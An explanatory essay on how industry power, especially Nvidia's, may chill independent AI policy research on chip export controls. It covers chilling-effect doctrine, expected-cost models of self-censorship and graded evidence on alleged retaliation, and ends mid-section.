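# Chilling effects of industry power on independent AI policy research

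## What is a chilling effect, and which AI policy research is at stake?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences. American lawyers coined the term in the 1950s for laws that frighten people out of saying things they have a right to say. People now also use it outside the courts, including about research on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers in that field depend on the companies they study for money, data, access to AI models or replies to emails. A researcher who fears losing one of these has a reason to self-censor by dropping, softening or delaying a paper, even if nobody has forbidden the work.

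### Where the idea comes from

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term "chilling effect" to a 1951 article by the legal scholar Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court made it famous during the Cold War, when it struck down a series of anti-communist statutes. The classic statement came in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a case about an Alabama libel rule that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that such a rule would suppress true statements along with false ones, because a critic may doubt "whether it can be proved in court" or fear the expense of trying. Policy research is full of claims, such as estimates, that can be right and still be very hard to prove.

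The first full theory came from another legal scholar, Frederick Schauer, in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He called deterrence the "very essence" of a chilling effect and explained how it extends to lawful speech. Courts make mistakes, and defending a case costs money even when the court gets it right. So even when a rational speaker knows that her statement is lawful, she weighs the expense and the chance that a judge will decide otherwise against what she gains by speaking, and sometimes she keeps quiet. Schauer had in mind fines, prison, civil damages and the loss of a government benefit. The last is closest to the position of a researcher, who risks losing a grant rather than going to prison.

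Schauer reserved the term "chilling effect" for the deterrence of lawful conduct. He considered it benign for a law to deter fraud, but worried about "invidious" chilling, which deters protected activity. An analyst suffers a chilling effect if the possibility that a company's lawyers will read her work leads her to delete a figure she still believes, but not if it leads her to recheck the figure, which probably improves her work.

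Penney doubts that people calculate this way. He cites a large body of experiments on decision-making and a review that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible", and argues that fear mostly pushes people towards saying what they think is acceptable. Much of his evidence comes from criminal law, where people often don't know the rules that are supposed to deter them. A policy analyst usually knows who pays her salary, so his objection is weaker here. But his point about acceptable speech still applies, because chilled people may write something safer rather than fall silent.

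In American constitutional law, the chilling effect doctrine applies only to government action. Youn (2013), in *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, defines a First Amendment chilling effect as the indirect result of "a governmental action". A company that stops funding a think tank does not violate the Constitution and may be exercising its own freedoms. Calling its conduct chilling therefore describes an effect without alleging an offence. Penney uses the term in this wider sense in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a later book, where he counts corporate and technological power among the causes.

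Judges have also been wary of plaintiffs who report only that they feel chilled. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court turned away people who feared army surveillance because a "subjective 'chill'" did not amount to a specific harm. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), it also turned away lawyers and journalists who feared interception of their calls. But in Meese v. Keene (1987), it heard an exhibitor of foreign films who showed that an official "political propaganda" label threatened his reputation and his chances of re-election. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, compares these cases and argues that the line between them is arbitrary. That may be true of the line as a rule about who can sue, but it is still useful for weighing evidence. A researcher's statement that she was afraid is some evidence of a chilling effect, but an email setting out what would happen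 to her if she published is much stronger evidence.

### Censorship, persuasion and lobbying

In a chilling effect, the author censors herself by deciding not to publish something she could have published. Censorship by someone else takes that choice away, as when a funder uses a contractual veto to block a paper.

Persuasion can lead to the same edit as fear. If a chipmaker shows an analyst that she has misread a specification, and she cuts the paragraph, nothing has gone wrong. A reasonable test is whether she would have made the same cut if the company had been unable to hurt her. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because they can't tell from a publication list whether a paper was withdrawn out of fear or because its evidence was weak.

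A company that tells senators a bill would cost it billions is lobbying officials, which is ordinary politics. So is publishing a rebuttal of a think tank's numbers, even a rude one. A phone call from a company vice-president to the head of a think tank to complain about a report is harder to classify. The vice-president may be correcting an error, reminding the think tank of next year's donation, or quite possibly both.

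### Three channels

Researchers can depend on companies in three main ways. One is funding dependence, which exists when a researcher or institution could not easily replace money from a funder that has a stake in the findings. It requires no threat or bad intent, because both sides can see what would happen if the money stopped.

Access retaliation occurs when a company withdraws data, models, accounts, briefings or contacts because it dislikes someone's work. The loss can end a line of research if nobody else holds the material. Retaliation is also hard to establish from outside, because companies close accounts and decline meetings for ordinary reasons too.

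Informal pressure includes complaints to employers, calls to donors, hostile press and similar steps that leave little public record. It can affect people who take no company money and need no company data, if their employer or a donor cares about the company's goodwill.

Formal legal demands, such as a subpoena to a critic, can add to all of these. They are the closest to the chilling effect Schauer described, and they leave a written record.

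### Who does the research, and what "independent" means

AI policy research comes from several kinds of institution, and the word "independent" promises something different in each.

Think tanks, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security, research policy and try to inform it. Their money comes mostly from gifts, grants and contracts, and a board of trustees appoints a president who is responsible for the budget. Independence here usually means that donors have no power to approve findings. Analysts seldom have tenure, so a manager who has to pay the staff may be the one who decides whether to risk displeasing a donor.

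University centres, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are covered by their university's rules on academic freedom. Those rules protect tenured professors well but give less protection to research fellows whose posts last only as long as a grant. These fellows write much of what the centres publish.

Advocacy nonprofits campaign for a position. They are independent of industry if they refuse its money, but they are not neutral, and readers should expect their research to support that position. Their boards must serve the organization's mission and, in practice, answer to the foundations and individuals who share it.

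Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They can reach their own conclusions and refuse payment from the developers they assess, but they still need those developers to give them access. A confidentiality agreement may then determine how much of their findings the public sees.

Companies' own policy teams are controlled by their employer, so they can have at most some latitude over what they publish. Their work is still worth considering because they see internal data that no one else has.

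So an institution can take no company money but depend on company access, or the reverse. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it takes company money, because American charities report their larger donors to the tax authorities but generally need not name them publicly. Chilling-effect doctrine has helped keep donors' names private. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), which *Chill* discusses at length, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their federal donor lists. The majority worried that disclosure would deter donors, although California kept the lists confidential.

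### Why chip export controls are the sharpest case

Export controls are government rules that forbid, or require a licence for, the sale of goods to certain countries or buyers. The goods here are the specialised chips that supply most of the processing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, and its conduct towards researchers is in dispute.

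Since October 2023, a central technical score in the rules has been "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay below that line. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 performs about 990 trillion, for a score near 15,800. But the score leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a finished model, and the H20's memory is fast. An analyst who argues that the rules should count memory speed is in effect arguing that a product worth billions of dollars should come off the market.

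Export controls put large sums at stake, even for Nvidia. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it sold about $17 billion of goods to China, roughly 13 percent of its revenue, and when the US government stopped H20 exports that April, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. AI developers also have a stake, which sometimes favors tighter controls. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts the argument of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that restrictions could hand the Chinese firm Huawei a protected market with the view of Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, that the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want those chips, so analysts it funds deserve the same scrutiny as those funded by Nvidia.

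Official figures are of limited help. Records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). All four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the licensing bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

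Licensing records don't include smuggled chips, so analysts have to estimate their number from court cases, resale listings, trade data and conversations with middlemen. The resulting ranges are wide. Few people outside government and the companies do this work, so a single estimate can end up in many hearings and draft bills. A high estimate helps those who want stricter enforcement, but also those who say the controls have failed. If two or three of these analysts stopped publishing, Congress would notice that it had fewer estimates but probably wouldn't know why.

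### The controls from 2022 to December 2026

- October 2022: the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightens the rules a year later, after Nvidia has brought out slower versions for Chinese buyers.
- April 2025: the Trump administration halts exports of the H20. Three months later it reverses itself, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes.
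- December 2025: Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before they sold advanced chips to China.
- December 2025: President Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200. The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).
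- 2026: Kessler presses his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive, and gave no reason.

The US government issued new export rules on 16 November. The next day, Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Nvidia's licensed sales of that generation of chips in China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The company left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast.

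On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, days after its chair had said it did "not intend" to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said it had relied on assurances from senior officials that his return posed no security risk. The White House confirmed that Trump had been "totally involved", according to Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The report that Trump dialled into a board meeting rests on a single unnamed source.

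Congress still questioned Huang. In a twelve-hour House interview on 1 December, he told lawmakers he did not believe the woman was a spy, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He also denied giving her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its documents, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about his China sales, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang is back in his job and still argues for licensed sales to China.

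## Why would a researcher stay silent when nobody has made a threat?

An analyst who studies Nvidia's sales to China may decide that a paper isn't worth the trouble even if the company has never contacted her. The simplest explanation, which is Schauer's, is that the analyst has weighed the risks. He considered the theory of chilling effects "just a branch of decision theory".

### The arithmetic of a small risk

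Let B be the benefit to the researcher of publishing, L the loss she would suffer if a company retaliated, and p the probability, as she sees it, that it would. Her expected loss is p × L, so she publishes if

B > p × L

and holds back if the expected loss is larger. Dividing both sides by L gives her break-even probability, which is B/L.

Even a small risk of retaliation can be enough to silence a researcher. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a paper is worth 2 units to her (a line on her CV, some citations, perhaps an invitation to testify) and retaliation would mean a loss of 100 (her job, and maybe her chance of another in the same small field). She breaks even at a risk of 2/100, or 2 percent. If she puts the risk at 1 percent, her expected loss is 1, so she would publish. But if she then hears at a conference that a company got somebody fired and raises her estimate to 3 percent,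 her expected loss rises to 3 and she drops the paper, although she still thinks there is a 97 percent chance that nothing would happen.

A rumour doesn't have to be true to keep a researcher silent. Levy (2022), in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, describes American truck drivers who believed that the electronic logs in their cabs sent data to the police in real time. They didn't, but the same devices did send other data to the drivers' employers, so the mistake was reasonable, and it changed how the drivers behaved. A researcher who can't tell which donors talk to which companies is in a similar position, so a company can frighten people without meaning to.

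B counts only the benefit to the researcher. If her paper spares the country a bad export rule, nearly all of the gain goes to other people, so a paper can be very valuable to the public and still fail her test. B also includes conviction and professional pride, which is why some people publish at risks that would stop their colleagues.

The director of a think tank has a harder version of the problem. Suppose one donor gives $1 million a year, 5 percent of the institution's $20 million budget. If an analyst costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overheads, that donor pays for five of them. A 3 percent chance of losing the donor over one paper is an expected loss of $30,000, which the institution could easily bear. But if the donor did leave, the director would lose the full $1 million and have to find it elsewhere or lay off five people, most of whom had nothing to do with the paper. She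 also faces the choice repeatedly. With ten such papers a year, each carrying an independent 3 percent risk, the chance of losing the donor that year is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

The researcher still has reasons to publish. Readers stop trusting a think tank that they suspect of burying papers, and other donors may lose trust in it too. If a company publicly punishes an institution over a paper, the paper may also get more readers than it otherwise would have. I expect these reasons to matter most at well-known institutions with many donors, and least at small centres that depend on two or three grants.

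### What follows if people reason this way

One visible punishment can silence many people, even if the company acted for a different reason. In a field of forty analysts, one colleague who loses her job is 2.5 percent of the field, which is above the break-even point in the example.

Junior staff have the most to lose. A tenured professor might lose a grant and some invitations, say an L of 20. With the same B of 2, she keeps publishing until the risk passes 10 percent. A fellow whose contract ends in June may lose her whole career in the field. Companies can also help researchers' careers. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warns of a "chilling effect" from industry's power to advance particular researchers, partly by funding them directly. A researcher who has never received such help can still hope for it, so she has something to lose by annoying the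 companies that provide it.

Most researchers can also soften a paper instead of dropping it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people who choose how much dissent to express, from 0 to 1, under an authority that might be a government or a corporation. The authority tolerates dissent up to some level and is more likely to notice stronger dissent.

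Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company tolerates criticism up to a strength of 0.2. It notices criticism of strength a with probability 0.5 + 0.5a, and imposes a flat penalty of 1 on whatever it notices above the limit. Researchers value each unit of candour at 2. A researcher who wants to write at 0.6 gains 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 by doing so instead of softening her criticism to 0.2, and her expected penalty is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so she is indifferent. Researchers who want to write at a strength between 0.2 and 0.6 soften their criticism to 0.2. Those who want to go above 0.6 publish in full, because they would lose more by softening their criticism than they expect to lose from the penalty.

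If the penalty instead grows by 2 for each unit above the limit, the pattern reverses. People who want to write at 0.6 or below say what they think, and harsher critics soften their work to 0.6. So a company that cuts off every critic completely may end up with many mild papers and a few very harsh ones, while a company that penalizes harsher criticism more heavily mostly gets rid of the very harsh ones.

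Daymude and colleagues also prove that for any population there is a policy that produces complete silence without punishing anyone. Under that policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a severe enough penalty, and everyone believes the threat. Real companies have much less power than this, since they can't see most unpublished drafts and have little leverage over people who need nothing from them. In the simulations, an authority that adjusted its policy step by step almost never suppressed dissent among people who were bold enough and moderately critical.

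Still, the result makes a chilling effect hard to investigate. Nobody observes retaliation when fear keeps every researcher silent, or when companies don't retaliate and researchers aren't worried. A lack of known cases is compatible with both, so it isn't a sign of fear.

### Following the crowd

Penney's explanation starts with uncertainty rather than the expected consequences of speaking out. He argues that people who don't know what they can safely say look at what others are saying and do the same. He draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move in the dark. People gave widely varying distances when they answered alone. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they converged on a common figure, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested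 them alone again.

Sherif's subjects conformed although nobody had threatened them, and a new fellow at a think tank may do the same. She may notice that her colleagues write about "the chip industry" and never name a manufacturer, take this for house style, and copy it. After two years she may sincerely think that naming companies is unprofessional. Unlike a researcher who stays silent after weighing the consequences, she may not know what she gave up.

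Penney's own evidence comes partly from a 2017 study in which he asked internet users how they would react to various scenarios. A vague new statute chilled them least, surveillance more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally most. He fits a "chilling effects curve" to these results, but a quadratic curve can fit any three such points, so the study supports the order of the effects but not the shape of the curve. The order doesn't settle the argument, because a personal threat also raises p. Penney accepts that deterrence matters when a threat has a particular target. In Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he lists the power of whoever makes the threat among the things that strengthen a chill, along with observation, uncertainty and personal targeting.

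The two accounts differ on what would help. A guaranteed salary reduces L, which should embolden someone who calculates. It may do little for someone who has absorbed a norm, because she would need to see respected colleagues publishing the kind of paper she avoids. Levy sees an opportunity here, since people who act together can change what counts as normal. She also points out that not everyone can conform. An analyst who has testified for tighter controls is a known critic whatever she writes next, so a bland paper may do little to protect her. I suspect calculation matters most once a company has singled somebody out, and habit explains more of the silence the rest of the time.

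### Selection and gifts

Research can come to favour a company's interests even if no researcher is afraid. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone. Their argument requires only that researchers use different methods and that the profession rewards merit.

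Suppose ten analysts study whether export controls work, and each writes one paper a year. Five use a method that tends to show the controls failing, and five use one that tends to show them succeeding. A chipmaker then funds assistants for the first five, who start writing three papers each. The share of papers that find failure rises from 5 in 10 to 15 in 20, though nobody has changed her mind or slanted a result. The well-funded analysts have longer publication lists, so they get the better jobs and train the next generation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this feedback between funding, publishing and promotion. Foundations that favour strict controls can tilt the field the other way by the same means.

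A company can even influence policymakers without funding any researchers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models propagandists who share only the convenient findings from real, independent research. This works where evidence is noisy enough for honest studies to disagree, as estimates of chip smuggling do. A lobbyist could mislead a senator without lying by showing only the three lowest estimates, even though the researchers who made them did nothing wrong.

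Gifts can also influence which questions researchers ask. A university centre that accepts three years of funding to study AI and productivity will hire economists who study productivity. Their work may be excellent and quite critical of the donor, but the centre has no one left to study smuggling. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports a similar bias in the topics of industry-linked research on social media. The recipients may not notice any influence. According to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), doctors assume that small gifts don't affect them much, but even small favours make people feel they ought to give something back.

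### What would count as evidence

When a researcher decides not to write a paper, the decision usually leaves no record, and she may be the only person who knows about it. People who fear retaliation usually ask reporters to withhold their names. A chilling effect would lead to such requests, but someone with a grudge would also make them.

The best evidence depends on the question. To find out what happened in one case, internal documents are best, followed by named and then anonymous testimony. To find out how common self-censorship or bias is, surveys and statistical comparisons are better than any number of vivid cases.

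An email in which an executive asks a think tank to dismiss an analyst shows what the executive wanted, but not that the think tank complied or that it wouldn't have dismissed her anyway. To establish that, an investigator would need the think tank's own records, such as a draft with a section struck out and a message explaining why. Such documents mostly become public through lawsuits and leaks, so a lawyer or a leaker has chosen what the public sees. Careful executives also make these requests by phone, which leaves no email to find.

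A named witness risks her reputation by giving her account, and the people she accuses can respond to it. She is a good source on what work she dropped and what someone said to her, but a weaker one on the company's motives, which she usually has to infer. Named witnesses are also unrepresentative, since they tend to be people who are secure enough to speak or who have already lost the job.

Readers can't judge an anonymous witness's motives or tell whether she saw the events herself. Several anonymous sources may have heard the same story from the same person, which makes them effectively one source. Their testimony is much stronger if the reporter has seen documents or if the sources had no contact with one another. On its own, it can establish that a fear is circulating but not that the company did what people fear. The fear still matters in the expected-cost account because even a false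 rumour raises p.

Surveys can reach people who would never call a reporter, and can suggest how many researchers censor themselves. But respondents have to judge what they would have written if the threat hadn't existed, which is hard. People who feel strongly are also more likely to reply, and people who have absorbed a norm may sincerely answer that nothing has ever held them back.

Statistical comparison doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. But Wikipedia has an enormous number of readers, while very few people write about chip smuggling. A job change and a parental leave could explain a drop from nine papers one year to six the next. Comparing sponsored with unsponsored papers can reveal a gap in their conclusions, but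 fear, selection and honest disagreement could each produce that gap.

Timing would help to distinguish fear from selection. Suppose a company's critic loses her job in a well-publicised case, and papers about the company then drop sharply among analysts whose employers take its money but not among tenured professors who take none. Fear would be a good explanation for that drop. Selection would more likely produce a gradual shift over several years, as institutions changed the kinds of researchers they hired.

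## Did Nvidia retaliate against researchers who back chip export controls?

Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia got a think-tank researcher fired or made one withdraw a paper. The company has publicly attacked supporters of export controls, and reporters' sources say it also complained to officials about particular people. One of those people, a Commerce Department staff member, lost their job. Researchers are reportedly afraid of Nvidia, but most of the evidence for this comes from one writer's conversations.

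Some of the allegations are much better supported than others. In the table, "moderate" means that people apparently in a position to know made the allegation to an established news organisation, but no supporting document has appeared. "Weak" means that nobody with first-hand knowledge has given a public account.

| Allegation | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia attacked supporters of controls as "doomers" | Its own statements | Strong |
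| Nvidia singled out the president of RAND | A New York Times report | Moderate |
| Nvidia's complaints contributed to the dismissal of a Commerce staff member | Five sources in the same report | Moderate |
| Researchers fear Nvidia | Conversations described by one writer | Moderate |
| Nvidia tried to get researchers fired or arranged hostile articles about them | Rumours | Weak |
| AI companies keep quiet because they need Nvidia's chips | Second-hand accounts, which Nvidia's chief executive disputes | Weak |
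| Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials about an investigation of a customer | Unnamed officials, in two news organisations | Moderate |
| That contact held the investigation back | Some of the same officials, against the government's account | Weak |

### The "doomer" campaign

On 9 September 2025, Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz of the New York Times reported on Nvidia's fight against the GAIN AI Act, a Republican proposal to give American chip buyers priority. According to a summary of the article on the financial site TipRanks, Nvidia's lobbyists presented the bill as a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

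Nvidia did some of this in public. In a statement that month, it dismissed an earlier Biden administration rule on worldwide chip sales as "doomer science fiction" and accused pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. This was harsh criticism of policy analysts, but because it was public, they could answer it.

The label poorly describes many people who support the controls. Someone can want to keep chips from the Chinese military without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. But the label could still hurt an analyst who wants Republican offices to read her work. In the previous section's calculation, it reduces the benefit of publishing, because a paper that her intended readers ignore isn't worth much to her. It can discourage her from publishing even if she isn't afraid of losing her job.

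This hostility also came from the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If Republican offices refused to meet with a researcher in 2025, she would have had trouble telling whether Nvidia or the White House was responsible.

Mickle and Metz also described a July call between Senate staff and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and reported that the company had singled out Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. Matheny had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and then advised the Biden White House on technology. This background made him a convenient target for Nvidia, which wanted Republicans to see the controls as a Democratic project.

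Teter runs Nvidia's lobbying as well as its legal and compliance work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026), so talking to Senate staff was part of his job. Criticising the head of a think tank to the people who read its reports is also fairly normal in Washington. The criticism would become informal pressure if its aim were to punish RAND for its views. RAND is more vulnerable to such pressure than most think tanks because most of its revenue comes from the federal government. But the Times did not report that Nvidia had asked anyone to cut RAND's contracts.

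### The dismissal at the Commerce Department

The most serious allegation in the Times article, made by five sources, is that complaints from Nvidia contributed to the Commerce Department's dismissal of a staff member whose position RAND partly funded.

Five sources are a lot for a story like this, but they support some parts of it better than others. Colleagues would know that the staff member had left, and several people could know that Nvidia had complained if they took the calls or heard about them at the time. It is much harder to know whether the complaints affected the decision, because that depends on what the decision-maker was thinking. The sources may also have heard from one another that the complaints played a part.

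The dismissal could have had other causes. In April 2025, President Trump removed several members of his National Security Council staff after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty. A Commerce employee with ties to an institution led by a former Biden adviser could have been at risk even without Nvidia's involvement. But a complaint from Nvidia would also have been more effective in this period, because the administration was already willing to remove people on the word of outsiders.

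Nvidia might also have had a legitimate complaint. American law has long allowed some nonprofit research organisations to lend staff to federal agencies and share the cost, but a company that the agency regulates can reasonably ask whether someone paid this way is impartial, especially as RAND has received large grants from a foundation concerned about AI risk. What the five sources reportedly said doesn't establish whether Nvidia asked the department to look into a conflict of interest or to get rid of a person because of her opinions.

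The staff member worked for the government, so the case isn't direct evidence of retaliation against independent researchers. It could still frighten them, because many AI policy analysts hope to work in government at some point, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is the obvious place for someone who studies chip controls. If they believe Nvidia can end such a job, they have a reason to be careful about what they say, even years before they apply for one.

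### What Steven Adler heard

In autumn 2025, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now writes the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI, published an account of the fear of Nvidia. He had been hearing about it for months from people who worked on AI policy. He collected details scattered online and spoke to a range of sources to check them. The rumours were that Nvidia had tried to get critics fired and was behind hostile articles about them.

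Adler wrote that there was "no smoking gun" of wrongdoing and described a pattern of fear that affected the policy debate whether or not the fear was justified. This is much weaker than the claim that Nvidia punishes researchers, and some people who have repeated it have dropped the caveat. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes Adler on the "widespread fear" directly after saying that Nvidia is "not afraid to play dirty" and has been accused of trying to push China hawks out of government. The essay offers no new witness. Adler was partly compiling what others had already reported, so someone who reads the Times, Adler and this essay might mistakenly think that three sources had confirmed the story.

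Adler's account is reasonable evidence that the fear exists. His admission that he had no proof makes the rest more believable, since he had little to gain from it. But his conversations can't show how common the fear is, because people who are afraid of Nvidia are more likely to talk to someone collecting such stories than people who never think about the company. Adler also worries about the dangers of advanced AI, which puts him close to the group that Nvidia was attacking.

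The rumours of attempted firings are particularly hard to check. If an employer refuses to dismiss a researcher, she keeps her job and may never learn about the request. The employer may not want to embarrass a powerful company over a request it refused. Failed attempts could therefore easily have stayed private, but the same rumours could also have spread if there were no attempts.

A case from January 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a media campaign. Several pro-Trump influencers posted similar arguments, with the same spelling mistake, against a chip export bill by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Mast accused them of taking money to copy Nvidia's talking points. The similarities suggested a shared source, but the publication ModelRepublic found no direct evidence of a paid campaign, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Even if Nvidia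 supplied the text, the posts targeted Mast's bill, not a researcher.

### Do AI companies keep quiet because they need chips?

Adler also heard that the major AI companies disagree with Nvidia about export controls and think its arguments are flawed, but won't say so because Nvidia could hurt their business. If true, this would affect researchers too, because AI companies know firsthand how much a shortage of chips slows them down, and that knowledge would help researchers estimate how much the controls slow Chinese developers.

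Nvidia's control over chip supply could have a chilling effect even if the company never threatened anyone. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has to decide who gets them first, and a developer that waits an extra three months may fall behind its competitors. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company allocates chips first come, first served. According to a summary on SemiWiki, Nvidia considers customers' forecasts, purchase orders and data centre readiness, then goes by the timing of the orders rather than selling to the highest bidder.

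It makes sense to check whether a data centre is ready, since the chips can't be used until it is. But someone at Nvidia makes that judgement, and other customers can't see how. A company that criticised Nvidia and then got its chips late might never find out whether it was being punished.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to treat customers fairly. Fortune (2024) explained that customers who suspect favouritism may order more chips than they need or switch to its rival AMD. Large cloud companies accounted for about 40 percent of Nvidia's data-centre business at the time, and several were designing their own chips. Punishing one of them over a policy paper could encourage the rest to speed up that work.

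The most direct public testimony about customers' fears came from a competitor. In February 2024, Jonathan Ross, who ran the chip firm Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it found out they were meeting its rivals. Ross spoke on the record, but he was describing other people's fears and had an interest in making Nvidia look like a bully. His complaint was also about customers dealing with competitors, so even if it was accurate, it doesn't show that Nvidia punishes customers for their views on China.

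In the Patel interview, Huang denied that Nvidia uses its allocation of chips to retaliate. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, a critical commentary on the interview, mentions the denial with some sarcasm. It argues that Nvidia and AMD are the only Western AI and chip companies that gain commercially from selling AI chips to China, and expresses surprise that the others haven't done more to support limits set by Congress. It suggests that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. The companies may also not have wanted to oppose a president who favoured the sales.

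In spring 2025, Anthropic called for tighter chip export controls and described smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bellies and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang later said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says about AI. Anthropic was better placed than most to argue with Nvidia because it relied heavily on chips from Google and Amazon.

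But in November 2025, despite their public quarrel, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic committed to using large amounts of Nvidia hardware, which made it more dependent on the company. Two months later, Amodei was still criticising chip sales to China, comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This is the best evidence against the claim, though a smaller developer with no other source of chips might not feel as safe.

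Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, publicly backed the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill too. Both companies stood to gain from the bill as large American buyers. Amazon may have kept its support private because it feared Nvidia, but companies also prefer not to disagree with their suppliers in public.

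### The case that this was ordinary lobbying

Nvidia has consistently and publicly argued that the controls harm the United States by protecting Huawei and encouraging Chinese developers to abandon American technology. When the Biden administration issued its last set of chip rules in January 2025, Nvidia attacked them immediately, and the government had opened a 120-day comment period, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company had billions of dollars at stake, so its opposition was to be expected.

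Even Hashim, who criticizes Huang in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, thinks he has to deny the implications of selling his best chips to China and is "certainly entitled to do so". ChinaTalk considers Huang naive about the military uses of AI and points out that he spent decades building a company that had almost no reason to deal with Washington. That background may make him blunter than an experienced lobbyist. This excuse is weaker for Teter, whom Deccan Chronicle describes as a "hard-charging Washington operator".

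According to Infobae's *El asesor legal de Nvidia reveló en el Congreso* (2026), Teter denied under oath to Congress that Nvidia had tried to weaken the export controls. He said the company negotiated licences for its H200 chip after the administration signalled in December 2025 that it was willing to allow sales. The denial is hard to reconcile with Huang's open campaign for looser rules, unless Teter meant something narrower.

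Nearly everything Nvidia is known to have done, including the insults, can be defended as ordinary lobbying. The dismissal at Commerce can be defended that way only if Nvidia's complaint was about a conflict of interest. An attempt to get a think-tank analyst fired over a paper could not be defended this way, so it matters a lot that this allegation is still only a rumour.

### The critics who published anyway

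If Nvidia tried to silence supporters of export controls, it largely failed. In July 2025, twenty national-security experts and former officials signed an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop sales of the H20 chip. In the following months, researchers produced the kind of figures Nvidia had most reason to object to.

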